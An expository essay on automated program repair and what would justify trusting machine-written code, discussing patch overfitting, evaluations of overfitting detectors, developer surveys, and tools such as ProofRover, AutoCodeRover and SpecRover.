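Suppose a program takes the square root of x − 5 without checking x, and fails a test with x = 0. The patch lets it take the root only if x > a. All eleven patches in which a is a whole number from 0 to 10 pass the test. The user then specifies that the program must never take the root of a negative number. With x = 4, the program breaks this rule if a is 0, 1, 2 or 3, which leaves 4 to 10. All seven remaining patches are safe, but only a = 4 takes the root whenever x − 5 has one. With a = 10, the program skips the root for x from 5 to 10. To exclude that patch, the user would have to specify when the program must take the root.

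The tool saves time by skipping paths that no remaining patch can reach. It also ranks the remaining patches, placing lower those that greatly change the order in which the program runs its statements. But it works within a time limit, so it may leave part of the input space unexplored.

### Questions for the developer

Gao and colleagues conclude that none of these techniques solves the problem perfectly, and that "the ultimate solution is to involve human in the loop". Reviewing patches is hard even for experts, so they describe a workflow in which developers judge values instead. Their example is a version of the FFmpeg bug in which the program subtracts 3 from the free space, stores the result as `remaining_space`, and stops if this is less than the width. Three candidate patches subtract 4, 5 or 6. With 12 bytes free, `remaining_space` would be 8, 7 or 6, and the developer tells the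 tool which value is correct. If the developer chooses 8, only the first patch remains, which is the correct one. The other two reject some valid images, an error that Fix2Fit's crash test cannot detect.

The survey justifies such questions because developers are usually better at reasoning about a program's outputs. But `remaining_space` is an intermediate value, and all three answers would make the failing test pass. A developer who knows that 8 is right must already know that the code needs four bytes more than the width, which is the fix. The questions will help more when they are about something the developer knows independently of the code, such as what a user should see.

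### Detection tools against random picking

Several of these ideas have also led to separate detectors, which take a finished patch and label it correct or overfitting. In *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques*, Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026) asked whether six of these detectors would save developers work. Two analyse the code without running it, two run the patched program, and two use machine learning.

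Earlier evaluations often pooled patches from different experiments, and some added human fixes to balance the numbers. Williams and colleagues wanted the mix of patches a developer would face, so they used two sets of patches for Java bugs, each produced under uniform conditions. Ten older repair tools produced the first set, in which 129 of 819 patches were correct. RepairLLaMA, which uses a language model, produced the second, in which 63 of 170 were correct.

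The baseline is a developer who inspects patches in random order. If a bug has N patches and K are correct, the chance of finding a correct one among n picks is

1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from N. With ten patches, four of them correct, five picks are enough for a 95% chance. A detector's score is the number of wrong patches it accepts, plus one.

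One detector failed on about half of the older tools' patches, so the researchers dropped it from this comparison. The older tools had produced a correct patch for 45 bugs. With the 95% target, random selection needed no more inspections than the best detector on 71% of these bugs, and no more than the worst detector on 96%. The researchers write in the abstract that random selection "outperforms" the detectors in these percentages of cases, but the percentages include ties.

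The comparison also understates the detectors' value. For 16 of the 45 bugs, every patch was correct, so no detector could do better than tie. On the other 29, the best detector beat random picking 13 times and the worst did so twice. The scoring also assumes that the developer reads every wrongly accepted patch before reaching a correct one. In the example with ten patches, a detector that accepted all of them would score 7, while random picking from the same ten needs only 5. The comparison also leaves out 47 bugs for which the older tools found only wrong patches. A detector that rejected all of those patches would save a developer a pointless search.

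The detectors also do poorly on error rates, which do not depend on this scoring. On the older tools' patches, Invalidator, which runs the program, accepted 92% of the correct patches but also 65% of the wrong ones. LLM4PatchCorrect, which uses a language model, rejected 87% of the wrong patches but also 55% of the correct ones. On RepairLLaMA's patches, no detector did significantly better than chance on a measure that accounts for both kinds of error. That set is small, but its patches are closer to the code that developers now have to review.

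These results are strongest as evidence against judging a patch by its appearance, whether by fixed rules or patterns learned from past fixes. They are weaker evidence against generated tests, though the two detectors that run the program did little better. Neither was Fix2Fit, which works on crashes, where a usable oracle exists. Williams and colleagues excluded detectors that need an additional oracle and did not test crash-free constraints, user specifications or questions to developers.

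## What would justify trust in machine-written code

Roychoudhury's group was already studying trust in automatic patches before language models wrote much code. For *Trust Enhancement Issues in Program Repair* (2021), Noller, Gao, Ridwan Shariffdeen and Roychoudhury asked software developers 35 questions in June 2021. They excluded some sets of answers and analysed the remaining 103.

Of the respondents, 72% were willing to review automatic patches. The same share would look at no more than five before losing interest, and 63% would wait at most an hour. Extra test cases would raise trust for 93%, but answering a tool's questions would for only 59%. Most wanted little contact with the tool after giving it the initial input. That preference is in tension with the 2022 survey's conclusion that the ultimate solution is to involve a human. A few well-chosen questions might still be acceptable,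 since 58% were willing to classify generated tests as passing or failing, typically up to ten.

Only 15% of the respondents were familiar with program repair, so most were predicting their reactions to something they had never used. Evidence that raises trust may also fail to justify it. 76% said they would trust a patch more if the tool showed how much code its tests covered, but the KLEE suite that accepted GenProg's wrong patch for the median program covered every branch of a correct solution.

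Noller and Gao then ran five repair tools on 60 bugs in open-source C projects, with a one-hour limit, and looked only at each tool's top ten patches. Concolic program repair found a correct patch for 8 bugs, but it was given the location of the fix and a constraint from the user. Without such help, Fix2Fit found correct patches for 2 bugs, Angelix for 1, and GenProg and Prophet for none. All the tools ran with default settings, so an expert might have got better results.

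### Repairing a language model's code

The 2022 survey ends by discussing Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote code from descriptions, and presents such models as an opportunity for repair tools that analyse programs. A tool might, for example, take several candidate programs from a model, work out which fragments are equivalent, and piece together a better one.

Their example is a program that should delete as few characters as possible from a string so that no three in a row are equal. Codex's version compares the character at each position i, counting from 0, with the two before it. If all three match, it deletes the one at i and subtracts 2 from i, and the loop then adds 1. The fix is to subtract 1 instead, so the loop checks the same position again.

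A hand trace shows that the original code correctly turns "leeetcode" into "leetcode", because stepping back too far only repeats a check there. But on "aaab", it deletes the character at position 2, steps back to position 1, and crashes when it looks for a character at position −1. A test suite would miss the bug if none of its strings began with three equal characters.

A repair tool called Recoder fixed this bug, and two years later general-purpose models could fix it too. *Automatic Programming* (Lyu, Ray and colleagues, 2024), which Roychoudhury co-wrote, reports that GPT-4 needed only the request "fix the issue please". The paper prints a shortened version of GPT-4's explanation, which recommends the right change but does not mention the crash.

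Lyu and colleagues expected models to make fewer syntax errors as they improved. They were less hopeful about what they call misaligned algorithms, where a program takes the wrong approach to all or part of a task. Requests in ordinary language are ambiguous, and a repair tool cannot resolve the ambiguity without other information about what the user wanted.

### The argument from accountability

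Roychoudhury developed this concern in an opinion article written with Corina Păsăreanu, Michael Pradel and Baishakhi Ray. The first version, *AI Software Engineer*, appeared in February 2025, and *Communications of the ACM* printed the article in May 2026.

Roychoudhury and colleagues begin by noting that programmers increasingly assemble code, much of it from AI or other sources they may have no reason to trust. For fifty years, software engineering concentrated on managing large programs and the teams that write them. The researchers expect trust in the assembled parts to become at least as important.

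Human code has bugs and security flaws too, so Roychoudhury and his co-authors ask why people trust it more. They attribute this partly to the perceived possibility of "passing the blame". A colleague can ask the developer about the code, and often accepts it partly because of the developer's reputation. An AI system lacks this standing, at least until such systems become commonplace. They conclude that AI software engineers need at least as much trust as human practice provides, and that testing, static analysis and formal verification should supply it.

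The step from blame to evidence is open to question. Accountability gives a person a reason to be careful and provides someone who can help when the code fails, and a proof does neither. A developer who approves an agent's patch can also answer for it, as for a colleague's patch. On this view, evidence gives the developer reasonable grounds for accepting accountability but doesn't replace it. The article concedes that human accountability is imperfect, since developers leave and take their knowledge with them.

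People could also come to trust an AI tool because of its reputation. Nine of the 103 questionnaire respondents mentioned a repair tool's reputation as a source of trust. But a long record of patches that passed weak tests would be a poor basis for that reputation.

In 2024, Lyu and colleagues used "passing the blame" for a different worry, that nobody will know what is at fault when a project containing generated code fails. They compared this to a PDF reader that stops working after an operating system update. The operating system may be fine, and the failure may come from a mistaken assumption about how the two programs interact. This is a stronger reason for concern about assembled code, because checking each part separately can miss such a failure.

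### Four sources of evidence

The opinion article proposes four ways to establish trust. The simplest is for the AI to write tests along with the code, working out the inputs and expected outputs from the request. Lyu and colleagues had described a version of this, in which a repair tool generates tests while ruling out candidate edits and submits those tests with the final change.

When one model writes both code and tests, both may reflect the same misinterpretation of the request. Suppose a developer asks a model for code that classifies triangles, and the model overlooks that some lengths cannot form one. Its code returns SCALENE for 1, 2 and 9, and its test expects SCALENE, so the test passes without revealing the mistake. Generating the expected output from the request therefore doesn't solve the oracle problem (how to determine the correct output), because that output depends on how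 the model interprets the request.

Specification inference works on individual functions. A request may describe what a whole system should do, but it rarely covers each function. An agent can search the code and infer what must be true before a function runs and what should be true afterwards. But the code may be wrong. From the faulty condition in the triangle program, an agent could infer that any triangle whose second and third sides differ is meant to be isosceles.

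Formal proofs can justify more trust than tests. The model writes the program in a language such as Dafny, together with statements about what the program should do, and a separate tool checks that the code satisfies them. The checker does not depend on the model's judgement, and a successful proof covers every input the statements cover. But the statements can leave out requirements. If they require only that a sorting function's output be in order, a function that overwrites its list with zeros will pass.

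Guardrails filter out malicious instructions before they reach the model and check the resulting code for known kinds of vulnerability. Like crash-free constraints, they help with security but do not show that the code computes the right result.

### Cross-checking code, specifications and tests

Roychoudhury and colleagues would compare these artefacts with one another. Generated tests check the patch, and inferred specifications check the tests' expected outputs. *Assured Automatic Programming via Large Language Models* (Mirchev, Costea and colleagues, including Roychoudhury, 2024) presents ProofRover, a tool that does this for Dafny programs. It identifies facts on which the code and its specification agree, treats them as fixed, and asks a language model to repair the parts that conflict. A verifier then checks the result.

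In one ProofRover example, a model writes a function that returns the position of the first odd number in an array, or −1 if there is none. The model's specification requires the number at the returned position to be odd and all earlier numbers to be even. The verifier rejects it, partly because no number exists at position −1. ProofRover repairs the specification by applying both requirements only when the returned position is inside the array. Replacing them with `true` would also satisfy the verifier, but it would not specify what the function should return.

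Tests can expose such an empty specification. Dafny checks a test against the function's specification, not its code. For the array (2, 3, 4), the specification must imply that the result is not negative, and `true` does not imply this. A second test expects −1 for (2, 2, 4), which leads ProofRover to add a third statement, that the result is −1 if every number is even.

This is an improvement, but a function that always returns −1 satisfies all three statements, because none of them requires the function to find an odd number when there is one. The test on (2, 3, 4) also reveals this gap, so the two tests need to be used together.

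If a trusted test is wrong, ProofRover can also make the code and specification wrong. For example, if the test requires minus the array's length where the code returns −1, the tool changes both the code and the specification to match. Making them agree doesn't show which was right. Mirchev and colleagues therefore have the tool translate the final specification back into ordinary language, so that the developer can judge whether it describes the intended behaviour.

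ProofRover brought code, specification and tests into agreement for about 30% of 253 small programs that the verifier had accepted but whose tests conflicted with the specification. This was only slightly more than a simple repair prompt achieved. For the programs ProofRover fixed, the final specifications ruled out more than the original ones. When the correct outputs in the tests were altered, the original specifications rejected an average of 27% of the altered outputs, and the final ones rejected 88%.

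Part of that rise may come from the method, since the final specifications had just been made to agree with tests. The programs were also chosen because of a conflict, so their specifications may have been weaker than usual. The experiments used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer models would probably do better. Even so, the 27% figure shows that calling a program "verified" can mean very little.

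Cross-checking is most informative when the artefacts come from different sources. A developer's own test, or an old test from the project, is less likely than a model-written test to repeat the model's misreading of what the code should do.

### AutoCodeRover and SpecRover

AutoCodeRover, which Roychoudhury's group announced in April 2024, looks for the intended behaviour in the structure of the existing code. It can search for a named class or function, whereas many other agents search files as text. It uses the results of each search to refine its analysis of the issue and choose the next search.

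In an August 2025 paper, Roychoudhury illustrates this with an issue about a class called `ModelChoiceField`, which checks what a user selects in a web form. The agent retrieves an outline of the class and sees two functions that might produce the error message, `validate` and `to_python`. It reads both and finds that `validate` only calls another class's version of the same function, so it concludes that the message in `to_python` needs to change.

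SpecRover, a successor, writes down the intended behaviour of each function it considers changing, and its reviewer agent judges both the patch and a test. In a March 2026 talk, Roychoudhury used SpecRover to argue that a tool's success rate matters less than its signal-to-noise ratio. He asked whether the user of a tool that is right 20% of the time must examine and reject the other 80% of its patches. He proposed that the developer should receive a patch only if the reviewer agent accepts both the patch and the test.

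Suppose 20 of 100 patches are correct, and the reviewer accepts 15 of those and 10 of the wrong ones. The developer then sees 25 patches, 60% of them correct instead of 20%, but misses 5 correct ones. That trade-off suits people who will look at five patches at most. The gain depends on the reviewer's ability to tell correct patches from wrong ones, and the overfitting detectors that Williams and colleagues tested did little better than chance on a language model's patches.

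The opinion article says AutoCodeRover reportedly worked better than Devin, an early commercial agent, and credits this largely to AutoCodeRover's attention to intent. The agents differed in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. The comparison is also dated, since Aleti, Ray and colleagues (2026) already list AutoCodeRover among "earlier generation agents" in *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers*.

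Roychoudhury's August 2025 paper discloses that he is a senior adviser to SonarSource, which sells code-checking tools and acquired AutoCodeRover as a spinoff. The opinion article mentions the acquisition, but only its reference list shows that he helped create AutoCodeRover. SonarSource stands to gain if developers decide that AI-written code needs more checking. This is a reason to want independent evidence for claims about the tool, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

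SonarSource has since built AutoCodeRover into SonarQube, its code analyser, to fix the problems that SonarQube warns about. As with the memory leak that Infer found, these fixes need to be checked by something other than the analyser.

### AI that checks AI

In the August 2025 paper, Roychoudhury writes that generalising from tests to the intended behaviour was found to be "a solution to combat the overfitting problem" in program repair, and that coding agents should therefore infer intent too. But SemFix and Angelix generalise from tests in this way, and most of their patches for student programs still overfitted.

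Roychoudhury also expects agents to produce more code than people can check, so he proposes using agents for verification and validation as well, including formal proofs. An agent could propose a proof, send it to a theorem prover, and revise it in response to the errors. The program's division into classes and functions would help the agent break the proof into smaller steps.

*Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) reports a system that generates machine-checked proofs for C programs, including Linux kernel modules, without human effort. The paper presents this as a step towards freeing people from reviewing AI-generated code, though someone still has to decide which properties to prove.

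In his March 2026 talk, Roychoudhury sketched a fuller arrangement in which a coding agent submits its changes with explanations, tests and proofs. A separate validation agent infers the intent, in ordinary language or as a formal contract, and calls on other agents to test and verify the code. Any failure or counterexample goes back for repair. He described this as a direction for research and gave no results for the whole system.

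By June 2026, his emphasis had moved further towards combining evidence. In *Agentic AI SE* (2026), Ray and Roychoudhury call for a "convergence of evidence" from testing, proofs, static analysis and AI-based review, and say that an agent should decline a task rather than invent an answer. The August 2025 paper had presented agents' explanations as a way to enhance trust. In the later slides, Ray and Roychoudhury point out that users mostly see an agent's own account of what it did, and ask whether such accounts are sufficient or trustworthy. One suggestion is to extract properties that a tool can test and show those to the user in plain language.

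### Use without trust

The opinion article opens by saying that fully automated AI software engineers are not yet widely deployed, and names trust as the key barrier. *Agentic AI Software Engineers* (2026), the printed version, repeats this. By late 2026 the claim about deployment is out of date, unless "fully automated" means that no person reviews the work. *Agentic Agile-V* (2026), a proposal for managing agents' work, takes as established that agents can plan a change, edit the files, run the tests and submit the result for review.

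The evidence that distrust slowed adoption was thin. The article cites a blog post about AI in workplaces generally, and the reason given in the post's title is "a lack of vision". In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of developers, as reported in IBM's *What is agentic engineering?*, 84% used AI for programming or intended to, while 46% distrusted its accuracy. The 84% includes people who had not started, and it doesn't separate autonomous agents from simpler assistants. Still, the survey suggests that many developers will use code they do not trust. That counts against the article's account of why adoption was slow, but it makes better evidence that code is correct more urgent, because distrust alone will not keep wrong code out of use.
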